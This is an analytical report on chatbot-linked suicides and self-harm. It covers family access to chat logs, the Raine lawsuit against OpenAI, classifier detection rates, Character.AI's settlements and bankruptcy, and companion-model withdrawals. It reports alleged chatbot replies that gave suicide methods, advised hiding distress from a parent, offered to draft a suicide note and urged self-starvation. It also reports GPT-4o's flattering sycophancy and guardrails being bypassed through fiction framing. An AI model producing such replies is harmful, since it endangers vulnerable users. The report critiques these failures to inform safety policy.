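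The right would probably cover any risk label a classifier had attached to Viktoria's messages and any staff notes about her. It might not cover the finding she most wanted, which was why the model failed. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that a legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, even though it contained some. OpenAI could similarly argue that an analysis of the failure is about its model, not about Viktoria. Her mother, Svitlana, could not have used the right in her own name because Viktoria was an adult.

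The regulation does not protect the data of people who have died, so each member state sets its own rules. French law lets people leave instructions for their data. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the parents of a 15-year-old girl had inherited her Facebook account. They wanted access to find out whether her death was a suicide. The reasoning could plausibly extend to a chatbot account, where the case for access may even be stronger because no other person wrote the replies and expected them to stay private.

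In the United Kingdom, a coroner investigating a child's death can ask the communications regulator, Ofcom, to use its powers under the Online Safety Act 2023 to make an online service hand over information about the child's use of it. A 2025 law added a power to make companies preserve the data in the meantime. Parliament wrote the 2023 Act mainly for social media and search engines, so it is less well suited to private conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI offers UK users a form for complaints about its compliance with the Act, which suggests it accepts some duties under it. The powers for investigating children's deaths would not have helped a family like Viktoria's, because she was 20. A coroner investigating an adult's death has general powers to demand evidence, but they are harder to enforce against a company abroad.

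American families are in a less certain position. Most states have adopted a uniform law under which an executor can obtain the content of a dead person's electronic communications if that person consented or a court directs it. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts what companies may disclose, and Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) discusses how it limits subpoenas to companies outside a lawsuit. How the Act applies to chatbots is unsettled. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) examined a government affidavit that seemed to treat ChatGPT's prompts and replies as protected communications. The affidavit did not make clear which of the Act's two categories of provider OpenAI belonged to, and its wording may just have come from a template for email warrants.

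Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut in August 2025 and then died by suicide. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoia. Fortune (2025) reported that the publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. The suit alleges that OpenAI declined to provide the full history. According to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement. Particle.news also relays an Ars Technica report that the company had no clear policy on users' data after death.

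Adams's estate was in a weak position outside court because she was not the user. Laws on digital inheritance serve the account holder's executor, while a victim's relatives generally have to sue. The missing messages could help either side, since they might contain worse encouragement than the public ones or repeated advice to get help.

In the case over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI told the court that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI may well have been entitled to use the chat history this way, but if a company can rely on the full record in court, it is hard to justify making another family sue before they can read theirs.

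Judges have since ordered disclosure in some cases, though not all of their reasons would apply to a suicide. A California judge gave OpenAI a few days to hand a living man's logs to lawyers for a woman who said she was in immediate danger from him, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But a New York judge quashed a subpoena for a user's records, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The judge protected the chats as preparation for a lawsuit, a reason that would rarely apply to a conversation about wanting to die.

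The broadest order, on 3 December 2026, concerned an 18-year-old who killed several people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI wanted the shooter's ChatGPT logs kept sealed, citing the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, among other grounds (Lee, 2026, *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*). The judge found no specific, compelling reason for secrecy and set their release for 8 December, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). The order keeps some identifying details and any practical guidance on weapons or explosives sealed, and a court could remove details of suicide methods in the same way. But the public has a much stronger interest in a mass shooting than in one person's private despair, so the decision is a weak argument for publishing the chats of someone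 who harmed nobody else.

### What the user might have wanted kept private

People tell chatbots things they have decided not to tell their families. If users expected their parents to inherit every conversation, some would write less, including those who now use a chatbot to build up the courage to speak to someone. Relatives can also be hurt by what they read. ChatGPT imagined Svitlana's reaction to her daughter's death and mocked it, describing her as "wailing" and mixing tears with accusations. If Viktoria had died, her mother might have found that passage while looking for an explanation.

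Investigating a complaint also affects the user's privacy, because somebody has to read the conversation. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that outside companies' staff review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent. A user who complains about a conversation can agree to have it reviewed. When a parent complains about an adult child's conversation, the child may not have agreed to a review, so the company should ask the child whenever it safely can.

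The best arrangement for access after death would let users decide in advance. Google and Apple already let account holders name someone who may receive their data when they die. Under the uniform law in most American states, a choice made through such a tool generally overrides a will. OpenAI could offer the same choice for ChatGPT, with an option to release nothing.

Many people, especially the young, will die without having chosen. The provider could then preserve the full log and give the next of kin a written account of any messages in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, with dates and enough context to understand them. A coroner or judge could read the rest and decide whether the family needs it. This would tell the family what the chatbot had written without automatically giving them everything their relative had confided to it.

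## Adam Raine and ChatGPT: messages flagged without action

Viktoria's mother could complain to OpenAI because her daughter had shown her the messages. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT only when they searched his devices after his death. They allege that OpenAI's software had already flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that the flags led to no intervention.

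### The death and the complaint

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old high school student in California. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first for homework, and later confided his suicidal thoughts to it. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI does not appear to dispute any of this.

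The parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam suicide methods, advised him against confiding in his mother, told him he did not owe anyone his survival and offered to help write a suicide note. He had allegedly told it about four earlier attempts. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it.

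OpenAI's moderation software scores messages and images for the probability that they concern self-harm. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The software also allegedly detected injuries in photographs he uploaded, but it gave his last photograph, which showed his preparations, a score of 0% for self-harm. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age. Even so, his parents allege that no safety feature ended a conversation, notified them or forced a handover to human help.

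It is unclear how the family's lawyers obtained these scores. The complaint presents them as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time, but the lawyers filed it before OpenAI had to hand over evidence. OpenAI also lets outside developers run text through its moderation software, so the lawyers may have scored the messages themselves. If they did, the scores show what the software could detect, but not that OpenAI had 377 flags on record while Adam was alive.

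The flagged messages were Adam's. The complaint has no matching count of flagged replies from ChatGPT, although the replies made this an incident. It does count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam's, but that total would include replies urging him to call a helpline as well as replies giving him a method.

In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, claiming that OpenAI had twice removed suicide safeguards to increase engagement, according to the summary in *News Alert* (2025). TechCrunch's *OpenAI requested memorial attendee list in ChatGPT suicide lawsuit* reports that the family dates one of these changes to February 2025. They allege that Adam's use then grew from dozens of chats a day in January, when 1.6% contained self-harm content, to 300 a day in April, when 17% did.

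That timing fits the family's theory, but it would also fit if Adam was getting worse for other reasons. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the original complaint. Seventeen percent of 300 is about 51 a day, while the original complaint put the flagged messages at just over 20 a week. The two figures probably measure different things.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also stated that Adam had told the chatbot he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. The family's own complaint supports the second point, quoting a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

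OpenAI's answer also put responsibility on Adam and the people around him. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, from NBC News, quotes OpenAI's argument that his own "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care" contributed to the harm, as did other people's failure to respond to his obvious distress. The company also said he had tried to get around ChatGPT's guardrails. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports OpenAI's argument that Adam had misused the product, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI also pointed to a limitation of liability under which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

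The referrals count in OpenAI's favor because they suggest that the safeguards worked many times, but they don't make up for a reply that gave Raine a method. The complaint describes ChatGPT suggesting help and then continuing the same conversation. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety group, told PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025) that mentioning a hotline while continuing to talk "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement".

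The complaint's account weakens the claim that Adam got around ChatGPT's guardrails. In that account, ChatGPT itself offered to help with a question about methods if he was asking for a piece of writing, and it answered after he later told it that he was building a character.

The argument from the terms of use is even weaker. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who want to hurt themselves, so it expected some users to raise the subject. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot about suicide is breaking a rule, but he is also one of the people the safeguards were meant to protect.

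Defendants in American lawsuits tend to raise every defence they might need, so some of this wording is routine. OpenAI may also be right about causation, but that would affect compensation, not whether ChatGPT's replies were wrong.

### The admission about long conversations

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post consistent with part of their account. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that its filters had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

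The post refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam, so it is an admission about ChatGPT in general. The complaint adds test results for GPT-4o, the model he used. According to the parents' reading of a later OpenAI document, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question and 73.5% over several turns. The multi-turn test may also have been harder in other ways, so conversation length might not explain the whole drop.

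Outside researchers missed the same problem. *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes a RAND Corporation study, published on the day of the lawsuit, that put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The chatbots regularly refused the six riskiest questions. But the researchers tested only single-turn conversations, so the study could not have found the failure that OpenAI described that same day.

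### How a provider can find an incident

Detection usually starts with the user's messages. A classifier scores each one, and the provider chooses a threshold above which some action follows. By the complaint's figures, a 90% threshold would have flagged 23 of Adam's messages, and a 50% threshold would have flagged 181. A lower threshold catches more people in danger, but it also flags more people who mention self-harm for other reasons, such as novelists and nursing students. At any threshold, many of the at-risk users the classifier finds will have received a good reply.

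To find incidents, the provider has to run a classifier on the chatbot's replies. OpenAI already does this to block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who are not logged in. After something has gone wrong, checking the replies matters more than checking users' messages, because an incident consists of what the chatbot wrote. A provider that scanned only users' messages would find many people in distress but couldn't tell which of them its chatbot had encouraged.

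The classifier also needs the message before each reply. When Adam explained his choice of date, ChatGPT allegedly answered "That makes complete sense," which a classifier would not flag without Adam's message.

Other signs appear only over one long conversation or several. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how a message can seem harmless alone but be part of a worrying pattern. Adam's last photograph is a plausible example. A picture with no person or injury in it may score low by itself, but this one followed months of messages about suicide. Software that tracked his flags over time could also have detected the rise from two or three a week to more than 20, and then the sudden stop. After that many flags, it would be worth checking on a user who goes quiet, even though most people who do have just lost interest in the app.

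Human reviewers then have to read what the software flags. In August 2025 OpenAI described a team that reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm other people and that could refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This is reasonable, since a police visit can frighten someone in crisis and expose what they wrote. But the same argument doesn't rule out having a trained employee read the conversation, which is much less intrusive.

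Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has internal procedures for safety concerns that come from outside its automated detection, such as a report from a user or a third party like a parent. The company considers how specific and imminent the suicide risk is when it assesses these concerns.

Once a company knows about a fault, it can also search its old logs. Suppose engineers discover in June that a model released in March tends to approve of suicide plans after several hours of conversation. The existing classifier let those replies through, so its flags are of little use. The engineers need to describe the faulty replies, build a classifier that recognises them, and test it on known cases before running it on the stored conversations since March. Reviewers check the results before anyone contacts the users.

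This search is the only way to find most of the people a newly discovered fault has already affected, because few of them will complain and those who have died can't. The company can also use the search to learn whether the fault affected one conversation or thousands.

Deletion and privacy settings limit what a search can find. A company can't check conversations it erased after users deleted them, temporary chats it kept only briefly, or business customers' chats that its contracts forbid it to store. If someone used the chatbot without logging in, the company may have the conversation but no address for contacting them. Adam's parents could read his chats because they were still on his devices. If he had deleted them, his family might never have known to ask about them.

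A provider could check its chatbot's replies before erasing them and keep a minimal record of any that encouraged self-harm: the account, the date, the model version and the type of fault. It could then tell the user that something had gone wrong, though not show them the exact words. This would be much better than keeping every conversation forever, since people have good reasons to delete chats about suicide. Even this small record is sensitive, because it reveals that the user had probably been talking about suicide, so the provider should set a date for deleting it and not use it for advertising or training.

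### How many flags would be right

Replies that encourage self-harm are presumably much rarer than users who show suicidal signs, so they are even harder to flag accurately. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week have ChatGPT conversations that contain explicit suicidal signs. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has one such conversation and that 1 in 1,000 of these conversations, or 1,200, contains a reply that encourages self-harm. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of those 1,200 (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the rest (its specificity).

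| Illustrative week | Encouraging reply | No encouraging reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,080 | 11,988 | 13,068 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 1,186,812 | 1,186,932 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,198,800 | 1,200,000 |

Only 1,080 of the 13,068 flags are correct, or about 8%. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations, but these outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

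Human review at this scale is feasible. If each flagged conversation took ten minutes to read, the week's flags would take about 2,180 hours, which is full-time work for about 55 reviewers. Long conversations like Adam's would take far more time. If each took half an hour, the company would need about 163 reviewers, a serious expense but one that a company with hundreds of millions of users could afford. A bigger worry is that reviewers could easily start to miss the conversations they were looking for, because they would spend their days reading about despair and only one in 12 conversations would be relevant.

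Automatic notices would work much worse. If the company told every flagged user that ChatGPT might have encouraged them to harm themselves, it would send about 11 mistaken notices for each correct one. Everyone who received a mistaken notice would also have shown suicidal signs. Some would be frightened, and some might stop confiding in anything or anyone. Another 120 people who did receive a reply encouraging self-harm would get no notice.

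When a message is flagged, a provider could automatically have a more cautious model write the next reply. This step, like pausing a companion chatbot's unprompted messages, is easy to take and reverse, and it does little harm if the flag is wrong.

A second classifier could reduce the number of flags that reviewers have to check. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would confirm 972 of the correct flags and only about 120 of the wrong ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice, both classifiers will tend to misjudge the same ambiguous conversations. If the second confirmed 20% of the wrong flags instead of 1%, only about 29% of the remaining flags would be right.

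The results depend heavily on numbers that only the provider can measure. If 1 conversation in 100 contained an encouraging reply, nearly half of the first classifier's flags would be correct. A specificity of 99.9% would have almost the same effect.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Neither company's published figures would fill in the table above, because most measure how well a model replies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from its new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o in 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected as likely to go wrong. If that estimate is right, the weakness OpenAI had acknowledged in August had shrunk considerably. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced further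 tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, from December 2025, reports that three Claude models replied appropriately to 98.6%, 98.7% and 99.3% of single requests that clearly signalled high risk. Anthropic also runs a classifier on conversations in its Claude app and shows a banner with a helpline when it detects a possible crisis. The percentages describe Claude's replies, so they don't show how many crises the classifier misses. They also come from single requests, the kind of test on which GPT-4o had scored 100%.

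The Raine complaint alleges that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company's moderation software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If accuracy means the share of all messages that the software labels correctly, we can learn very little from this figure. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, so a program that labelled every message harmless would be 99.95% accurate without detecting any of those messages.

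OpenAI's safety summaries are short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. In its 2026 figures, OpenAI gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. That level of accuracy may be good enough for making ChatGPT more careful, but it would be a poor basis for contacting a user about something they might not have written.

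None of this shows what share of replies that encourage self-harm a classifier catches, or what share of its flags are correct. A provider could measure both by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations and a larger sample of unflagged ones. The public would learn more about incidents from the results than from another test of the newest model.

### OpenAI's response to the family

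When the lawsuit became public, O'Brien and Ortutay reported, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was "deeply saddened by Mr. Raine's passing" and that its thoughts were with his family. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a 120-day plan that included passing sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before replying. OpenAI also promised parental controls, introduced that September, which can alert parents to signs of danger. These changes may well protect other teenagers. The Raines' lawsuit had sought such safeguards as well as damages, so the changes partly met its demands, though OpenAI did not present them that way.

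OpenAI was much harder on the family in the lawsuit. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company's lawyers had asked for documents from Adam's memorial services. According to Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*, the request covered videos, photographs, eulogies, guestbooks and lists of people who attended. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

OpenAI may have wanted to find people who could describe Adam before he used ChatGPT, which is relevant to its claim about earlier risk factors. It has since said it seeks only relevant information. But it could have asked for the names of people who knew about his mental health without asking for the eulogies. The request as reported would also give the company's lawyers a list of mourners, many of them probably teenagers, who might then fear a subpoena for attending a friend's memorial.

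OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day the company filed its answer in court, begins its passage on the case with "deepest sympathies" for the family's "unimaginable loss". OpenAI then warns that the answer includes "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life circumstances, and objects that the parents quoted selected parts of his chats. That objection is fair, since excerpts in a lawsuit are never a neutral sample. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public. According to OpenAI's December update, the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

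The cruellest part of OpenAI's court answer, whatever its legal purpose, was the line about other people failing to respond to Adam's distress. The line most obviously refers to his parents, who allege that ChatGPT had advised him to hide that distress from his mother. If his distress was obvious to those around him, it should have been at least as obvious to OpenAI, whose software was flagging his messages every week.

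In February 2026, soon after a California court grouped this case with others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment on such cases. That is fair for causation, which may take years to settle. But the company had the full transcripts by November 2025 at the latest, and it could judge ChatGPT's replies without knowing why Adam died. Its support staff had already made such a judgment in July, when they told Viktoria's mother that the messages to her daughter were unacceptable. None of OpenAI's public statements about Adam says the same of the messages he received. The company could have acknowledged that ChatGPT should never have offered to help a 16-year-old write a suicide note and still contested everything else in court.

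## Character.AI: settling with families and closing chat to minors

OpenAI is still fighting the Raines in court. Character.AI contested similar lawsuits for more than a year, stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters, and then settled. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021. Its users create chatbots, often based on fictional characters or celebrities, and talk to those that other people have made.

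### Two deaths and the first changes

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her mother, Cynthia, told the BBC that she spent months examining Juliana's phone before she found hours of conversations with chatbots from Character.AI, a company she had never heard of. Some of the chats had turned sexual, and one chatbot continued a sexual scene after Juliana told it to "quit it". Juliana had also confided her anxieties, and by Cynthia's account, a chatbot answered that the people who cared about her would not want to know she felt that way. Cynthia had been just down the hallway, and she believes she could have intervened if anyone had alerted her.

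Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after using the app for ten months. He had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* describes the lawsuit that his mother, Megan Garcia, filed in October 2024. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot asked Sewell whhe had a plan for suicide and, when he was unsure of the details, replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." At another point, the chatbot told him not to even consider suicide. In their last exchange, it asked him to "come home". He asked what would happen if he did so right now, and it urged him to.

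Character.AI offered the family its condolences through the press and declined to discuss the lawsuit. It pointed to safety measures introduced over the previous six months, including a pop-up that displayed a suicide prevention lifeline when certain terms came up in a chat. It also promised to make its models less likely to show minors sensitive or suggestive content. It later launched a separate model for under-18s and began notifying teenagers who spent more than an hour on the platform, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

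The pop-up would probably have missed Sewell's last exchange because the quoted messages never mention suicide. A pop-up also leaves the chatbot's reply on the screen, so a user could see a helpline number beside a message telling him to go ahead. The separate model for teenagers addressed that problem better, at least for those who had given their real age.

In court, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output. It compared the case to a 1980s lawsuit against Ozzy Osbourne by parents who blamed one of his songs for their son's suicide. The argument has some merit, because people use the app to write fiction, some of it dark, and a company liable for every disturbing line would probably ban most of it. But Osbourne recorded his song for a general audience, while the chatbot generated its replies for a boy who had just told it he was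 thinking about suicide. In May 2025, the judge let the main claims proceed, saying she was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage. Like OpenAI, Character.AI could have acknowledged that the replies were wrong while still defending itself in court.

### Closing chat to under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. The company would also introduce age checks and build other ways for teenagers to use the characters, such as making videos and stories. The announcement apologised to teenagers for removing a feature they liked, but not for anything a chatbot had written.

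Closing chat to minors was a much larger step than a pop-up, and child safety advocates praised it. But it relied on the company knowing who was under 18, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the age checks would work. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate, and that the replacement feature, Stories, let minors set up scenes with explicit relationships and violence.

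The ban was also voluntary, so the company or a later owner could lift it. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, 40 attorneys general raised this with the court. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their concern that the restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them.

### What the settlements repaired

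In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits from families in Florida, Colorado, Texas and New York. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024, but denied any role in developing the company's products. The cases included those brought by Garcia and by Juliana Peralta's parents. One concerned a living user, a 17-year-old in Texas who had begun to injure himself. *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (Tiku, 2026) describes screenshots from that case in which a chatbot suggested self-harm as a way to cope with sadness.

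Very little is known about the terms, and nobody has published the sums. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings and no details of what the companies had agreed to. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

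About a week later, Character.AI and the families' law firm issued a joint statement, which Duffy quotes in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The statement credits the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety and says the families will continue their education and advocacy work. The settlements therefore don't seem to bar the families from speaking about chatbots in general. It is less clear whether they can discuss what they learned about their own children's cases. The quoted passages don't explain why the chatbots wrote what they did.

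The families may have good reasons to be satisfied with the settlement. A trial could have brought years of hearings, with lawyers searching their children's lives for other causes of the harm, as OpenAI's lawyers did when they asked for the eulogies from Adam Raine's memorial. Settlement money can also pay for treatment for a child who survived. Fairplay, a child safety group, said in its *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026) that the families had received "some small measure of justice", but it did not want anyone to see the settlement as an ending.

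Other users got much less from the settlements, which added nothing to what Garcia had already made public by publishing parts of the chats in her lawsuit and testifying before the Senate. A trial might have shown whether Character.AI's software flagged Sewell's messages, whether anyone at the company read them, and how many other teenagers had received similar replies. It might also have produced a clear ruling on whether an AI company is liable for its model's output. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Tiku that the settlements could prevent such a ruling.

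Settlements can be more public than this. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with 52 attorneys general over harm to children, according to Fortune (2026). The suicide-prevention charity SAVE lists some of the published terms. One requires Meta to notify supervising parents if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and parents can check whether it does. The comparison is a little unfair to Character.AI, because state governments usually have to publish their settlements and grieving families may want privacy. But a company could still publish what went wrong and what it changed while keeping the sum and the children's messages confidential.

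### What Kentucky made public

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI the day after the judge dismissed Garcia's case. Many passages in the public complaint were blacked out until Coleman filed an unredacted version in October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several conversations that allegedly took place in 2025. One chatbot called a user who was unhappy about their appearance "ugly as hell" and advised them to starve themselves. Another encouraged a user who was considering self-injury and suggested how to make it feel more intense. The filing alleges that at least some of the users were children.

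A March 2025 email to Character.AI's help centre is the most important evidence for judging the company's response. In it, a user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked their mental illness and told them to kill themselves. By then Garcia's lawsuit was five months old and the lifeline pop-up had been in place for at least as long. Character.AI had a direct report of an incident, much as Glimpse AI did when Nowatzki wrote to it. Horwitz does not mention whether or how the help centre answered, which is the first thing the company should explain.

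Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the filing, though it has said in general that it prioritises users' safety. The allegations deserve some caution because it is unclear how the chats came about, and some may have been tests or deliberate provocations, as in Nowatzki's and McCarthy's cases. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried the app and could not reproduce the behaviour. The company may well have fixed it, but one journalist's short trial covers only a handful of the app's many characters.

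Four days after Horwitz's report, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

Bankruptcy could limit compensation for people the chatbots harmed who have not yet sued. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The buyer would get the app, the brand and the models, while people with older complaints would generally have to claim against whatever money the old company has left. Users can't file a claim for an incident they don't recognise as one, but if Character.AI had searched its logs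 and told affected users while it was solvent, they could have decided for themselves whether to claim. State enforcement cases like Kentucky's can usually continue during a bankruptcy, but collecting money from the company becomes much harder.

### Losing a companion

Closing a chatbot protects people from further bad replies, but it also cuts off users who had come to rely on it, some of whom may be suicidal. Lawyers for the families suing Character.AI had wanted stronger protection for children, yet they told Nolan they were worried about how suddenly losing access would affect emotionally dependent teenagers.

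The best-studied case is Replika, whose maker removed erotic role-play without warning in February 2023, around the time Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users complained that their companions had become cold and no longer seemed like themselves. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. In March the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

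Julian De Freitas, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They compared posts on the Reddit forum from before and after the update, then tested their explanation with surveys and experiments. Users who felt that their companion had become somebody else tended to mourn it and to value the new version less. In another part of the study, users of companion apps felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. People who post on a forum during a scandal are probably more upset than those who don't, so the posts can't show how common grief was among all Replika users. The experiments help identify what causes the grief, but participants who imagine losing a companion may react differently from people who have lost one.

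The companion app Soulmate, which shut down completely in September 2023, offers a useful comparison. The communication researcher Jaime Banks collected written accounts from 58 of its users and analysed them in *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Their reactions ranged from indifference to a grief they compared to a death. Some said goodbye to their companions, and some tried to rebuild them on other apps. Fifty-eight volunteers are too few to estimate how many people suffer badly. But the range of reactions suggests that many users will be indifferent, so a provider doesn't need to treat everyone as bereaved, though it does need a way to find those who are.

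Some of those users may have leaned on the chatbot in a crisis. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and people still using an app are likely to think well of it, so it does not prove that Replika prevented any suicides. But a student who believes it did will still experience its removal as the loss of a safeguard. None of these studies can show whether withdrawing a chatbot leads to suicide attempts, but a provider planning a withdrawal should allow for the possibility.

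### The model people wanted back

OpenAI has withdrawn versions of GPT-4o several times, with very different reactions. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and three days later it began to undo it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that held flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other test results looked good.

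OpenAI's users had little reason to miss the new version, because they had used it for only a few days and got the old one back. They also learned more about the cause within a week than Character.AI's users learned from 15 months of litigation and five settlements. OpenAI could be candid more easily because it was not admitting to any particular injury. Still, its post shows that a provider can explain a fault in its model promptly and in some detail without waiting for a court.

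The reaction was much angrier in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Within days it restored the older model for paying subscribers. Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the "Keep4o" protest that followed. Some users depended on the model for their work, and others described it as a companion. Lai found that losing the choice of model played an important part in turning individual complaints into a collective protest. That suggests some of the anger was about how OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which a company can change even if it can't prevent grief.

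OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though on a service as large as ChatGPT that could be hundreds of thousands of people. This time OpenAI went ahead despite further protests.

Adam Raine had used GPT-4o, though OpenAI did not present the model's retirement as a remedy for harm. GPT-4o's warmth was what its defenders most wanted to keep, and it may also have made the harmful replies more persuasive. A provider can't assume that a user who begs to keep a model has been safe with it. Viktoria, whom ChatGPT had encouraged to die, told the BBC that she and the chatbot had "such a friendly communication".

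### What a careful withdrawal includes

| Withdrawal | Advance notice | How access ended |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | At once |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | At once, when GPT-5 launched |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Nearly four weeks | A falling daily limit, then a ban |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Two weeks | On a single date |

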